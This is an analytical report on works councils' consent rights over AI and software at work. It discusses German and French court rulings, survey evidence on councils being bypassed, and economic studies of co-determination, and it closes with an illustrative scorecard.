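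Employers and unions had prepared their positions well before July. According to the programme for the labour law section of the German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), the employers' confederation BDA presented an opinion by professors on modernising the law at the beginning of 2026. Lawyers close to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) had published a complete draft for a new Works Constitution Act in April 2022. Employers criticise works councils' extensive rights over digitalisation, while unions complain that the councils have little or no say over decisions taken abroad. The unions' complaint is relevant to updates if a foreign parent company chooses the software for its German subsidiary.

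The conference debated the subject in Erfurt on 16 and 17 September 2026, with votes on its resolutions scheduled for the second afternoon. The resolutions are recommendations by lawyers and do not bind parliament. The programme also covered whether the individual workplace is still the right unit for electing representatives, and whether the law needs separate councils for workplaces, companies and groups. For cloud software, simplifying these levels could save more time than a deadline, because no council can start reviewing an update while two of them are arguing about which is responsible.

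Two weeks before the conference, employers had also called for more freedom to act in crises and when restructuring companies, dpa-AFX reported. Those demands go far beyond software updates, so IG Metall understandably treated the proposals as an attack on works councils in general. A narrow proposal on updates might have had a better chance, but both sides could expect to trade it for something else.

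Unions also want new legislation, though with a different aim. The DGB's special newsletter from February, *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), calls for clear new rules, including on co-determination. DGB chair Yasmin Fahimi says the introduction of AI in companies is often still problematic. Klengel considers standards above the company level indispensable. Such standards would be especially useful for updates if a public body examined each new version of a widely used assistant.

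*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* reported in December 2026 that unions and employers did not agree on the role of co-determination in their joint AI paper. The government must therefore write its own rule or leave the question to individual companies.

A compromise on updates may be possible. The law could require new consent for updates that add a way to monitor employees, change the system's purpose or remove a human decision, and only a notice for other updates. Employers would gain certainty about routine changes. Councils would gain rights over purpose and human decisions that no. 6 gives them only partly or not at all, and employers might refuse for that reason. The law would still have to specify who decides in doubtful cases. A standing panel that rules quickly would suit updates better than a conciliation committee that the two sides must first appoint.

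### Approving rules instead of systems

Under framework agreements, change classes and fast tracks, representatives approve rules, and someone else decides whether a particular system complies with them. One can object that this is no longer consent, because a council that signed in March has not agreed to the assistant in use in September and may never have heard of it.

Germany's Federal Labour Court has long held that a works council may agree to rules that let the employer act without asking each time, but may not give the employer sole control over a matter that requires consent. An agreement that allowed "all future updates" to a monitoring system would therefore probably not be permitted. The council could probably allow updates that add no logs and no new uses of existing logs, because it would have decided the important question itself.

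A council can also have more influence by approving rules than by approving products. If it approved products, a council with 110 places on its agenda and 720 changes to consider would spend its time on whichever changes arrived first. A single rule that no system may rank employees applies to all 60 products, including those the council never examines. Parliaments also approve general rules, and few people would say that a law lacks consent because nobody voted on each case it applies to.

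The comparison holds only if the rule is precise enough for someone else to apply. Suppose the housing company's agreement allows the assistant to draft replies to tenants, requires a caseworker to send them, and prohibits any output about named employees. The September change clearly breaks this rule, and the council can demand that the company switch the function off or seek new consent. If the agreement instead permits "AI support in customer service in line with the company's principles for responsible AI", the same change complies, or the employer can at least claim that it does. A council that signs the second version gives up most of its power to refuse, although it may still receive information and take part in reviews.

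Even a precise rule can fail when a model does something that neither side thought of. The council could not have forbidden the assistant to infer from tenants' complaints which caseworker was ill if nobody in March imagined that it could. Such an inference requires no new function and may never be announced. An agreement can give the council the right to reopen negotiations when a system shows an ability that the original file did not describe, and to suspend the use of that ability until the negotiations end. The council cannot stop the developer from releasing a model with that ability, but it can stop the employer from relying on the consent given in March to use it.

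## Finding and stopping deployment without consent

A works council can reopen negotiations over a changed system only if it learns of the change. No German authority routinely checks whether employers have obtained consent, so a council usually has to find out for itself that it was bypassed and then decide whether to take its employer to court. The best evidence on how often management leaves councils out is a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute that studies digitalisation.

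### The Weizenbaum survey

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* is based on telephone interviews with managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all of which had works councils. Council members, mostly chairs, also answered questions at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The researchers drew random samples within quotas. About half the companies had more than 250 employees and the rest had between 50 and 249. The sample covered manufacturing, energy and services such as trade, logistics, IT and finance, so the results describe fairly large companies in industries where AI is common.

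In 2025, 53 percent of the councils said that management regularly involved them in introducing new technology, 44 percent in monitoring its use and 35 percent in planning it. The 2024 figures were 53, 46 and 40 percent, and the differences are not statistically significant. Management involved councils no more often even though, over the same year, the share of companies regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50 to 62 percent and councils became better informed about AI.

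| What works councils reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough training on offer | 42% | 57% |
| No steps taken to build up AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| Use of the right to an outside AI expert | 16% | 17% |
| Dispute with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Companies with a special agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

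The rise in AI agreements is probably real, because among the 160 companies the researchers reached in both years, the number with such an agreement rose from 2 to 12. Still, the 31 agreements in 2025 equal only about 13 percent of the councils interviewed. Access to outside advice got worse, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They suspect that some disputes over what counts as AI are partly about money, because the employer has to pay for the council's expert.

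*Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) describes "two worlds" of co-determination, each covering about half the companies. In the cooperative world, management regularly involves the works council, and the two sides seldom disagree about AI. In the conflict-ridden world, management involves the council occasionally or never, and the council has to fight even for rights that the law guarantees. The study found both worlds in every industry and size class, though cooperation was somewhat more common in larger companies. Krzywdzinski concludes that long-standing habits between management and council matter a great deal.

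All these councils have the same legal rights, but a council will use its right to refuse only if it knows about the system, has time to study it and is willing to start a dispute. In the first round, only 11 percent of the councils that management rarely or never involved thought they had enough information to understand the AI in use, compared with 41 percent of the others. Only 21 percent had enough time, compared with 50 percent. The councils with the most reason to enforce their rights were therefore the least able to do so. Another reason the figure for planning is low is that the law gives councils only information and consultation rights at that stage.

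The survey doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The question about involvement concerned new technology in general, and a machine that records nothing about employees may not need consent. Some councils also had a works agreement that already covered new software, so management could have followed the rules without involving them again.

The study also cannot show what cooperation achieves. In the first round, 38 percent of managers in the conflict-ridden companies thought employees' acceptance of AI was low, compared with 24 percent in the cooperative ones. Involving the council may make employees more willing to accept AI. But companies whose staff already trust management probably find it easier to involve the council, and companies that plan to cut jobs have a reason to avoid it. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* nevertheless said that the success of AI depends on co-determination,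 and that employees in companies with early involvement reported less stress from the new systems. The researchers interviewed only managers and council members, so they have no reports from ordinary employees.

### How systems get past a works council

Works councils may be unaware of much of the AI in their workplaces. Gerst (2026) compares two surveys in *KI und Macht*, a presentation from the union IG Metall. Works councils reported AI in 27 percent of workplaces in February 2025, while 62 percent of employees in a study by four research bodies said they used it. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of workplaces and the second is a share of employees, which gives large workplaces more weight. But the gap is wide enough to suggest a good deal of informal use.

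A system can get past a council in several ways, and most of them leave a trace in records the company already keeps.

| Route | Sign | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Endless pilot | No end date, and more users every month | List of user accounts by month |
| Feature switched on by the supplier | A function that nobody ordered | Supplier's announcements and the administrator's settings |
| Private accounts | Traffic from work computers to AI websites | Monthly totals by website, without names |
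| Purchase made abroad | A login page for a product that no German manager bought | Licence charges from the parent company |
| Notice after signing | A contract older than the first letter to the council | Both dates |

Pilots are the hardest to judge because companies often have a good reason to run one. In the 2025 survey, 40 companies had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, and 21 had dropped one in personnel, so many pilots do test something. A pilot is more suspicious if management can't name a result that would make it give up the tool, because it has then probably already decided to keep it. The length of pilots was in dispute at 51 percent of the companies that rarely or never involved their council, and at 19 percent of the others.

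Supplier features and private accounts can surprise managers too. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, noticed that staff were increasingly connecting to commercial AI sites from their work computers. The council should ask for totals of such use rather than names, as with the review of logs. The use it finds may not need consent, as the Hamburg ruling on private ChatGPT accounts showed.

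German managers have a poor defence if they say that a software purchase was out of their hands because a foreign parent company made it for the whole group. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court ruled on a case in which employees had to scan their fingerprints to enter a customer's building. It held that the employer needed its own works council's consent before sending staff there, even though the customer owned the scanner, and had to arrange its contract with the customer accordingly. By the same reasoning, a German subsidiary would have to make sure that its parent leaves room for an agreement with the works council.

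If a company tells the council about an AI system only after signing the contract, the council can still refuse because the system isn't in use yet. But the company has already committed money, so a refusal looks wasteful. Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026) advises companies to check the council's rights before they acquire an AI system.

### Court orders in Germany

A German works council that finds unapproved monitoring software can ask a labour court to forbid its use. Until 1994, the First Senate of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) allowed this only if the employer had grossly violated its duties, although most lower courts refused to follow it. The senate reversed its position that year in a dispute over pay supplements at a hypermarket. Its decision, *Unterlassungsanspruch des Betriebsrats bei Verletzung von Mitbestimmungsrechten aus § 87 BetrVG*, entitles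 a council to an order stopping any measure that breaches its rights under section 87.

The court reasoned that the legislature wanted employers to act on these matters only with the council's consent, and gave no sign that it would tolerate even a temporary breach. It pointed to an exception for shipping that lets a captain make a provisional arrangement without the council if the ship urgently needs one to keep running. Section 87 contains no such rule for employers on land. The court left open whether an employer might act alone in an emergency.

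The hypermarket's council still lost. It had asked the court to forbid every one-sided change to how the supplements were distributed, and the court rejected the whole application because some of those changes would not have needed the council's consent. A council that asks for a ban on "all AI tools" risks the same result if even one of them, such as a harmless translation program, does not need its consent. It should name the product and the function it wants stopped.

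A council can also forfeit its protection by refusing to negotiate. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Unterlassungsansprüche* (2019) concerns a hospital in Lower Saxony with about 335 employees, whose council rejected part of nearly every monthly rota from March 2015. The council usually refused to help set up a conciliation committee, so the hospital applied to the labour court for one almost every month. At one committee meeting, the chair told the council to raise its objections to particular rotas, but it raised none. The hospital published the rotas anyway. One lower court sided with the council completely and another in part, but the Federal Labour Court dismissed all the council's applications as an abuse of its rights. The court limited this defence to exceptional and especially serious cases, so an employer can't rely on it merely because a council is slow.

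In the hospital case, the council had asked for a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach of the order. The strength of that threat depends on how the court counts breaches. The insurer in the earlier example saved €50,000 a month with its claims software. If the court counted a whole month of forbidden use as one breach, even the maximum fine would leave the insurer €40,000 better off. If it counted each working day separately, the fines could reach €200,000 a month. A council should therefore ask for wording that makes each day, or each affected employee, a separate breach. The Act also provides for fines of up to €10,000 if an employer fails to give certain information on time, but a large company could treat that as a minor cost.

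Employees have some protection even if no court has stopped the system. If a measure needed consent and didn't get it, German courts generally treat it as ineffective where it would disadvantage an employee. An employer that introduces rules for an AI assistant without the council's required consent will therefore struggle to discipline someone for breaking them. This gives careful employers a reason to obtain consent.

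The protection is weaker when an employer wants to use evidence in court. In 2007 the Federal Labour Court declined to exclude evidence merely because the employer had obtained it without the council's consent. An employer could run unapproved monitoring software, catch an employee stealing and still use the records in court, unless the monitoring violated the employee's personal rights too seriously. A consent requirement would be harder to evade if it barred employers from using such records against staff, though a court might then have to ignore proof of theft.

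### French rulings on running AI tools

The most detailed recent rulings on AI tools already in use come from France, where works councils have a right to be consulted about a tool but can't refuse it. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the council before introducing new technology and may not start until the consultation ends. A court can therefore suspend a tool temporarily. Deliberately bypassing the council can also be a criminal offence. A guide to AI for employee representatives from the union federation Solidaires covers employers that "forget" to consult.

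In the best-known case, a company presented several AI applications to its council in January 2024, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* adds that the company thought informing the council was enough, and that the council went to court in June. The company then opened a consultation but kept the tools running. It told the court in Nanterre, near Paris, that the tools were still in an experimental phase.

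On 14 February 2025, the judge suspended the tools until the consultation was complete. All the employees concerned were already using them at least in part, so the judge regarded the pilot as the first stage of the rollout. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, reports a penalty of €1,000 for each day of continued use and €5,000 in provisional damages for the council. The company had also argued that the two months allowed for the consultation had expired, which the law would count as a negative opinion from the council. The judge rejected this argument because the period was still running when the council sued.

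Later rulings have gone both ways, although most favour the councils.

| Court and date | Tool | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Suspension | New technology likely to affect employees' work |
| Paris, September 2025 | Platform for generative AI at France Télévisions | Suspension | Plans to give all staff access, without any consultation |
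| Paris, September 2025 | New version of the same company's personnel chatbot | No consultation needed | Same technology, in the judge's view |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Skills software at the IT company CS Group | Suspension | Use of the data in appraisals, for all staff |
| Paris, February 2026 | Copilot | No consultation needed | Voluntary four-month trial |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | AI tools for editors at a media company | Suspension | New to the company and likely to change the work |

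The Créteil order followed repeated refusals to consult. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes it as the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology, a ground that does not require a council to prove that the tool will do harm.

France Télévisions opened its platform to about 800 people in 2024 and later planned to extend it to everyone. It argued that the platform was optional and only gave staff safer access to tools they could already find online. The judge replied that users could also build their own assistants to automate tasks, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). The company had to suspend the rollout or pay €1,500 a day for up to six months, roughly €270,000 at most.

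The same judge let the company keep its new chatbot, which answers questions about matters such as leave. The council had given its opinion on the first version in 2022, and the judge thought the second mainly added topics and documents. This reasoning is weak, because the company had replaced the old language software with a large language model, and its own papers listed drafting, summarising and translating among the new functions. The company also argued that it couldn't suspend the chatbot because the supplier had stopped maintaining the old version. The judge didn't need to decide this, but the issue may well come up again, since a court that orders an employer to switch off a new version can't make it go back to one that no longer works.

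In the CS Group case, the court in Nanterre looked instead at what the company would do with the software. Two of the company's units had used a program in which employees listed their skills and produced CVs. When the licence ran out, the company chose two replacements, both with AI. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) accepts that the old program already used AI and that the new functions were not substantially greater. It still finds that consultation was required, because the company now wanted all employees to use the software and planned to draw on the data in annual appraisals. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that effects on employees now count for more than technical novelty. This makes sense, because a familiar program can do new harm once managers use its output to judge people.

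The judge ruled that the employer did not have to consult the council about Copilot because volunteers were testing it for four months and the employer had not yet decided to keep it. The judge also found little effect on working conditions and held that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* notes that the council had based its case on a major change to health, safety or working conditions. The council could have relied instead on the introduction of new technology, as other councils had, though CMS doubts that this would have helped.

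In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a specialist media company that had set rules for using tools such as ChatGPT and put its own editorial assistant on the intranet. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court counted a technology as new if it was new to the company, however common it was elsewhere. Some employees had already been using AI on their own, but this did not excuse the employer from consulting the council. Otherwise, an employer could avoid consultation by tolerating private use before introducing its own tool.

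Employers' lawyers object that some of these consultations come too late to be useful. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau criticises the France Télévisions ruling because the judge admitted that the platform's effects were not precisely known. He argues that a suspension has drawbacks and makes sense only if the employer can still change its plans in response. That is reasonable, but he concedes that a company can halt an AI tool more easily than an office move. And if courts refused to suspend tools already in use, employers would gain by deploying them before anyone noticed.

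The rulings make it fairly clear that a genuine trial has a fixed end date, a small group of volunteer users, and an outcome the employer has not already decided. In Germany, section 87 contains no exception for trials, so even a small one can need consent if it records what employees do. A council could consent in advance to genuine trials, provided that access ends automatically on the last day.

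### Obstruction and dependence

An employer can also avoid a refusal by preventing a works council from being formed. It may intimidate the organisers of an election, delay handing over the list of employees or try to dismiss likely candidates. Obstructing an election is a crime in Germany, punishable by up to a year in prison. But prosecutors act only if a body such as the electoral board or a union in the company asks them to, and in a workplace without a council there may be no one willing to ask.

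German law gives organisers some help. Employers must support the electoral board and pay for the election (Loschelder, *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht*, January 2026). Since 2021, the first six employees who sign the invitation to an election meeting have had special protection against dismissal. For a consent requirement outside the workplace, the equivalent would be a rule that a company can't deploy the system until the affected group has a functioning representative body, but German law has no such rule.

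Once a council is in office, the employer must not hinder its work. In *Unterlassungsanspruch des Betriebsrats wegen Behinderung der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2023), the Munich regional labour court held that any unjustified interference counts as hindrance, whether or not the employer intended it, and that the council can obtain an order to stop it. This could help a council whose employer blocks its access to the intranet during a dispute, but it is less help when the employer answers every question late.

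Dependence on the employer is harder to prohibit because it is part of how councils work, and an employer can benefit from it without breaking any law. The employer pays for the council's office, training and experts, and makes decisions about the careers its members will return to. A manager who is short of staff can make members feel guilty about every council meeting. Even among the councils that management regularly involved, only half said they had enough time to study AI.

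### Volkswagen and the bribery of a council chair

The best-documented case of an employer buying a council's goodwill is Volkswagen, whose works council is among the most powerful in Germany. Over about ten years, the company paid Klaus Volkert, the chair of its group works council, nearly €2 million in secret bonuses. It also paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for council members. The payments became known in 2005, and Peter Hartz, the board member responsible for personnel, confessed. In 2007 a court in Braunschweig gave Hartz a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of €576,000, and in 2008 it sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

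The convictions don't establish which decisions Volkert would have made differently without the money, and one scandal can't show how common such payments are. But the scandal does point to a risk of bribery that grows with the strength of the right. An employer has little reason to bribe the chair of a council it only has to listen to, but may find a bribe worthwhile if the chair can hold up a project worth millions by refusing to sign. The people who elected the chair may not notice, since a bought agreement can look much like a sensible compromise.

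Employers can also favour council members by overpaying them. Members who do no other work should earn what they would have earned in a normal career, which somebody has to estimate. In January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of Volkswagen managers accused of paying council members far too much. Overpayment is less blatant than secret bonuses, but a chair who would lose half their income on leaving office may hesitate to refuse a project the employer especially wants.

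Requiring a vote by the whole council makes it harder to buy consent from one person. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled on works agreements that lacked such a vote, including a parallel case recorded in Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsvereinbarung* (2026). According to the July issue of Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026), the result is that nobody can rely on such an agreement, even after 15 years. An employer that accepts a chair's signature without asking for the council's resolution may therefore never have had consent. The vote protects employees better if the other members have read the agreement and the workforce can see its terms and what the council's full-time members earn.

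## Measuring what consent requirements do to firms and workers

Even a diligent and honest works council can do more harm than good if it delays useful software and catches few bad features. Economists have published many studies of employee representation, but hardly any isolate the effect of the right to refuse a particular system. The most convincing studies cover seats on company boards or advisory councils. Works councils do have a right to refuse, but researchers studying them have had to rely on weaker comparisons.

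### Board seats and advisory councils

Critics of employee power have long predicted that it discourages investment. An owner who expects employees to demand higher pay once a new machine is running may decide not to buy it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company could likewise decide against an AI system if it expected the works council to demand large concessions in return for its consent.

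Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested the prediction using a change in German law. Until August 1994, stock corporations had to give at least a third of their supervisory board seats to employee representatives. The legislature then exempted new corporations with up to 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their employee representatives. The researchers compared corporations founded within two years on either side of the cutoff, which were probably alike in most other ways, and found no sign that founders had waited for the new rule.

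Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 4 percent. Employee directors also didn't reduce investment. Corporations that had them had, if anything, more capital per employee, and their value added per employee was 2 to 8 percent higher.

Those figures come from the revised version of August 2020. In the first version, Jäger and colleagues reported 16 to 21 percent more value added per employee and 40 to 50 percent more fixed capital. For the revision, they used a smaller sample of companies linked to social security records. Citations of the study should use the later figures, and such a large change is a reason to treat the size of the productivity gain with caution.

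The study is good evidence against the fear that any formal power for employees scares off investors. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a consent requirement, because shareholders can always outvote a third of the board.

The clearest benefits appeared in Finland, where employees received an even weaker right. A 1991 law entitled employees of firms with at least 150 staff to representation in company decisions. Employers and employees could negotiate the form of representation, and most settled on an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, employees could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or in the management group. Employers had to accept representatives if employees wanted them, but didn't have to follow their advice.

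*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish firms above and below the size threshold before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 7 percent more in the larger firms, with a margin of error from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. The share of employees who lost their jobs and did not move straight to another fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 percent. Neither sick leave nor the rate at which people left for other employers changed measurably. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect on job losses may not hold in better years.

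The best evidence that involving employees makes firms more productive comes from a law that gave them almost no power to refuse anything, which is awkward for supporters of a consent requirement. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a summary of this research, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) suggest that designs close to pure voice, which improve the exchange of information without giving workers control over decisions, can bring measurable gains. Supporters can fairly reply that they want a consent requirement to prevent harm, which output per worker doesn't measure. But they then have to give up the argument that the requirement pays for itself, at least until somebody has tested one.

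Jäger and Schoefer, with Shakked Noy, also studied the national effects of ten major co-determination reforms among 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of others and found no significant effect on wage growth, employees' share of national income, productivity growth or growth in output per head, though the margins of error were wide. A more recent study of large French firms, which had to add employee directors from 2015, produced results similar to those from Germany and Finland, even though French industrial relations are far more hostile.

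Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for such small effects. The laws give employees little formal authority, many European workplaces already involve their staff informally, and unions and labour law already deal with many of the same problems. If the first explanation is right, the results can't be extended to a stronger right such as a veto over software. *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, a review that covers works councils as well as boards, also predicts only mild improvements for workers and firms and little shift in power.

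### Works councils and new technology

Studies of whether German works councils slow digitalisation come closer to the question, but their results conflict.

*Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a study by Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, which found that German workplaces with a works council used fewer digital technologies than those without one. The effect was reversed where many employees had physically demanding jobs. One plausible reason is that councils welcome machines that do heavy lifting but hesitate over software that times workers. If so, they are doing roughly what a consent requirement is meant to do. But the lower overall use could just as well mean that councils kept out useful software.

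In *Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*, Stettes (2024) found no clear difference in technology adoption between companies with and without a works council. He works for IW, an economic institute close to employers, which asked managers at 631 companies in spring 2022 which of nine technologies, including AI, cloud services and 3D printing, their company had introduced in the previous two years. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, he found that companies with a council had introduced 0.01 fewer technologies on average. He concludes that councils neither drive nor hinder digitalisation, and even cites Genz and colleagues in support.

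The survey found no clear difference, but it was imprecise enough to miss a substantial slowdown. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a council ran from 0.4 fewer technologies to 0.4 more, and the average company had introduced fewer than one. The chance of introducing at least one technology was 9 percentage points lower in companies with a council, with a margin from 27 points lower to 8 points higher. The survey also recorded whether a company had introduced a technology but not how long that had taken, so a project that the council delayed by eight months would count in full if it was finished within the two years.

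Burdin and colleagues studied the use of data analytics to monitor employees' performance, the technology that consent rights most often cover. In a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, managers were more likely to use it in workplaces with employee representatives. The result held when the researchers compared workplaces just above and just below the legal size thresholds for representation, so company size is less likely to explain it.

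Monitoring is more common where employees have representatives who could oppose it, which seems odd. Burdin and colleagues explain this with a model in which monitoring backfires if employees resent it and work less willingly. In the model, representatives negotiate limits on how managers may use the data, which makes employees more accepting of monitoring and the software more useful to the employer.

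The result counts against the claim that representation blocks such software, but it doesn't show that the monitoring was less intrusive. The researchers know only whether a workplace used these analytics, so a company that shows managers averages for groups of five counts the same as one that ranks every employee by name. The survey also combines countries where works councils must approve monitoring technology with countries where they need only be informed or consulted, so the overall result can't show whether a right to refuse has a different effect from a right to comment.

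There is even less evidence on AI itself. *AI on the Workplace*, a draft that Domadenik Muren and Končan describe as very preliminary, uses a 2022 OECD survey of 5,334 finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries. In five of the countries, workers whose firms had union representatives were more likely to report that the firm used AI. Consulting employees was also associated with AI use in five countries, most strongly in Germany. But firms introducing AI have more to consult their staff about, so AI may well have led to the consultation rather than the other way round. Having non-union representatives, probably the category closest to works councils, was not significantly associated with AI use in Germany. The Weizenbaum survey can't be used to compare firms with and without works councils, because every company in it had one.

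### The Böckler Foundation's claim

In October 2026 the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung announced in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that co-determined companies are more successful at digitalisation. The underlying research is about employee seats on supervisory boards, though the headline could lead readers to think of works councils negotiating over software.

A team led by Marc Steffen Rapp of Marburg and Michael Wolff of Göttingen, both professors of business administration, examined about 500 listed companies from 2010 to 2020. Half of them, 252, were German, and 111 of these had employee directors. The researchers combined four measures into an index of digital transformation:

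- digital technologies and patents
- the share of revenue from digital products and services
- a chief digital officer on the executive board
- key digital skills

Companies with employee directors scored 0.13 on average, significantly more than companies without them. The advantage was largest in companies with many lines of business or widely scattered shareholders. The index has no natural unit, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much the advantage matters in practice.

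German law requires employee directors above certain staff numbers, so co-determined companies are larger than other German companies and comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The team instead matched each German company with one from another European country that had a similar size, industry and range of businesses but no employee directors. This is a sensible way to deal with size, but a co-determined company now also differs from its match in being German, and German companies may hold more patents for reasons unrelated to their boards. The 141 German companies without employee directors can be used to test this. If they also outscore their foreign matches, at least part of the advantage has to do with Germany.

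Selection also makes the effects of co-determination harder to measure. The foundation itself complains that companies use European and foreign legal forms to avoid employee directors. Owners who do this probably run their companies differently in other ways, so the companies that remain co-determined aren't a random group.

Even if employee directors cause the advantage, the index measures a company's inventions, sales and staff, not how quickly employees get new software or whether that software treats them fairly. A company could hold dozens of digital patents and still take a year to agree with its works council on shift-planning software. The data also end in 2020, before companies began introducing general-purpose assistants.

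The foundation has an interest in the result. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung describes itself as the co-determination, research and scholarship organisation of the union confederation DGB, and its institute funded the study. In the announcement, the foundation also warns that the "EU Inc.", a planned European company form, would threaten co-determination. Rapp and Wolff's earlier report for the foundation, *Starke Mitbestimmung* (2019), found that co-determined companies came through the financial crisis better. These ties don't make the statistics wrong, and university researchers often take outside funding.

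The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's wider survey of the literature is more balanced than its headline. The foundation's *Mitbestimmung* reports that two of its researchers counted the results of 63 quantitative studies of employee directors. A third of the studies found positive effects, a third found none, 19 percent found negative effects and 14 percent found both positive and negative effects. Studies of innovation and investment were almost all favourable, while five of the six on stock market value were unfavourable. The count gives a careful study of a legal reform the same weight as a simple comparison of large and small firms, so it is a poor way to find out which side is right. It also does not cover works councils.

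### The employers' evidence on delay

Employers' case against works councils concerns the right institution but includes hardly any measurements. CMS reports significant hold-ups without figures, and GÖRG's estimate of several months for new software is based on the law firm's experience. Both firms advise companies in these disputes, so they see the negotiations that went badly enough to need a lawyer and rarely those that the two sides settled informally. A survey of works council chairs who are proud of their agreements would have the opposite bias.

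The IW survey has the best numbers from the employers' side, and they only partly support the complaint. Among companies that had introduced new production processes or working methods, 56 percent reported at least occasional conflict over reorganisation, compared with around 30 percent of the others. But Stettes points out that the question didn't establish who was in conflict with whom. Employees can quarrel with managers, or with each other, in a company that has never had a works council, and a dispute doesn't necessarily delay anything.

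Stettes argues that there is no empirical basis for giving works councils more rights in order to promote digitalisation. His results support this, since he found no sign that works councils promote it. He also found no sign that they prevent it, which removes an argument for cutting their rights. This second finding is more credible given his institute's interest, because employers would have hoped for a different result.

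Employers don't usually claim that works councils should have no say in digitalisation. In *#FutureWorkDebatte*, a discussion organised by Germany's academy of engineering sciences, acatech, a panel that included representatives of the employers' confederation BDA and the union ver.di agreed that digitalisation needs co-determination to work, provided that co-determination keeps up with technology. The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed, which companies could measure quite easily by recording when the council first heard of a system, when it received a complete file, when it agreed, and when the software was otherwise ready for use. If employers' associations collected these four dates from a few hundred members, including those with no complaints, they would have much better evidence than they do now.

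### Larger firms and uncounted harms

Almost every comparison of companies with and without works councils has the same problem. Companies with councils are larger and older, and both size and age affect how a company uses technology. A large company can afford an AI department, while an old one may have software from the 1990s that new systems can't connect to.

Comparing AI use in companies with and without works councils can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60 percent of large companies and 20 percent of small ones use AI, and works councils have no effect on AI use. If 80 percent of companies with councils are large, compared with 20 percent of those without, then 52 percent of companies with councils use AI, compared with 28 percent of those without. A researcher who ignored company size would wrongly credit the councils with a gain of 24 percentage points.

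Researchers can adjust for size, as Stettes did, but not for everything that leads employees to elect a council. Employees may elect one because they expect job cuts, for instance, and a company in trouble may also have no money for new software. The German and Finnish board studies avoid much of this problem because a date or staff number determined which companies had to accept representatives. German works councils have no such cutoff, since they exist only where employees choose to elect them.

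The second obstacle is that researchers can find wages, output and the number of new technologies in official records or easily ask about them in surveys, but nobody records the harms that were avoided.

| Study | Employees' representatives | Could they hold up a system? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues, Germany | A third of the board | No, shareholders can outvote them | Wages, capital, productivity |
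| Harju and colleagues, Finland | Mostly advisory councils | No | Productivity, job losses, job quality |
| Genz and colleagues, Germany | Works councils | Yes, if it can monitor employees | Use of digital technologies |
| Stettes, Germany | Works councils | Yes, if it can monitor employees | Number of new technologies |
| Burdin and colleagues, Europe | Various bodies | In some countries | Use of monitoring software |
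| Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, Germany | Up to half the board | No, the chair can break a tie | Index of digital transformation |

The usual measures can make a consent requirement look like a failure when it has succeeded. If a works council stops software that would have made call-centre staff work 5 percent faster and fall ill more often, the company's productivity is lower than it would have been. The sick leave the council prevented might have shown up only years later or in another employer's figures. None of these studies covers customers whose claims an insurer wrongly rejects.

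### A scorecard for one consent requirement

National statistics are unlikely to settle whether a particular consent requirement works, but the organisation that runs it can collect better evidence. Suppose a company keeps a record for one year and gets the invented results below. To keep the arithmetic simple, each harmful system has one harmful feature.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Systems proposed | 40 |
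| Systems reviewed | 24 |
| Systems with a harmful feature | 15, of which 10 reviewed |
| Harmful features removed by the review | 8 |
| Harmless systems refused without good reason | 3 of the 14 reviewed |
| Delay caused by the review | 80 weeks in total |
| Missed harms found within a year of launch | 4 of 7 |

The works council can say that it caught eight of the ten harmful systems it reviewed, or 80 percent. Employees can reply that seven of the company's 15 harmful systems still went into use, so the consent requirement stopped only 53 percent. If the council reviewed the same 24 systems without mistakes, it would catch ten of the 15, or 67 percent. If it reviewed all 40 systems as accurately as it does now, it would catch twelve, or 80 percent. This company would therefore gain more from requiring consent for more systems than from better experts, provided the council had time for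 16 more reviews.

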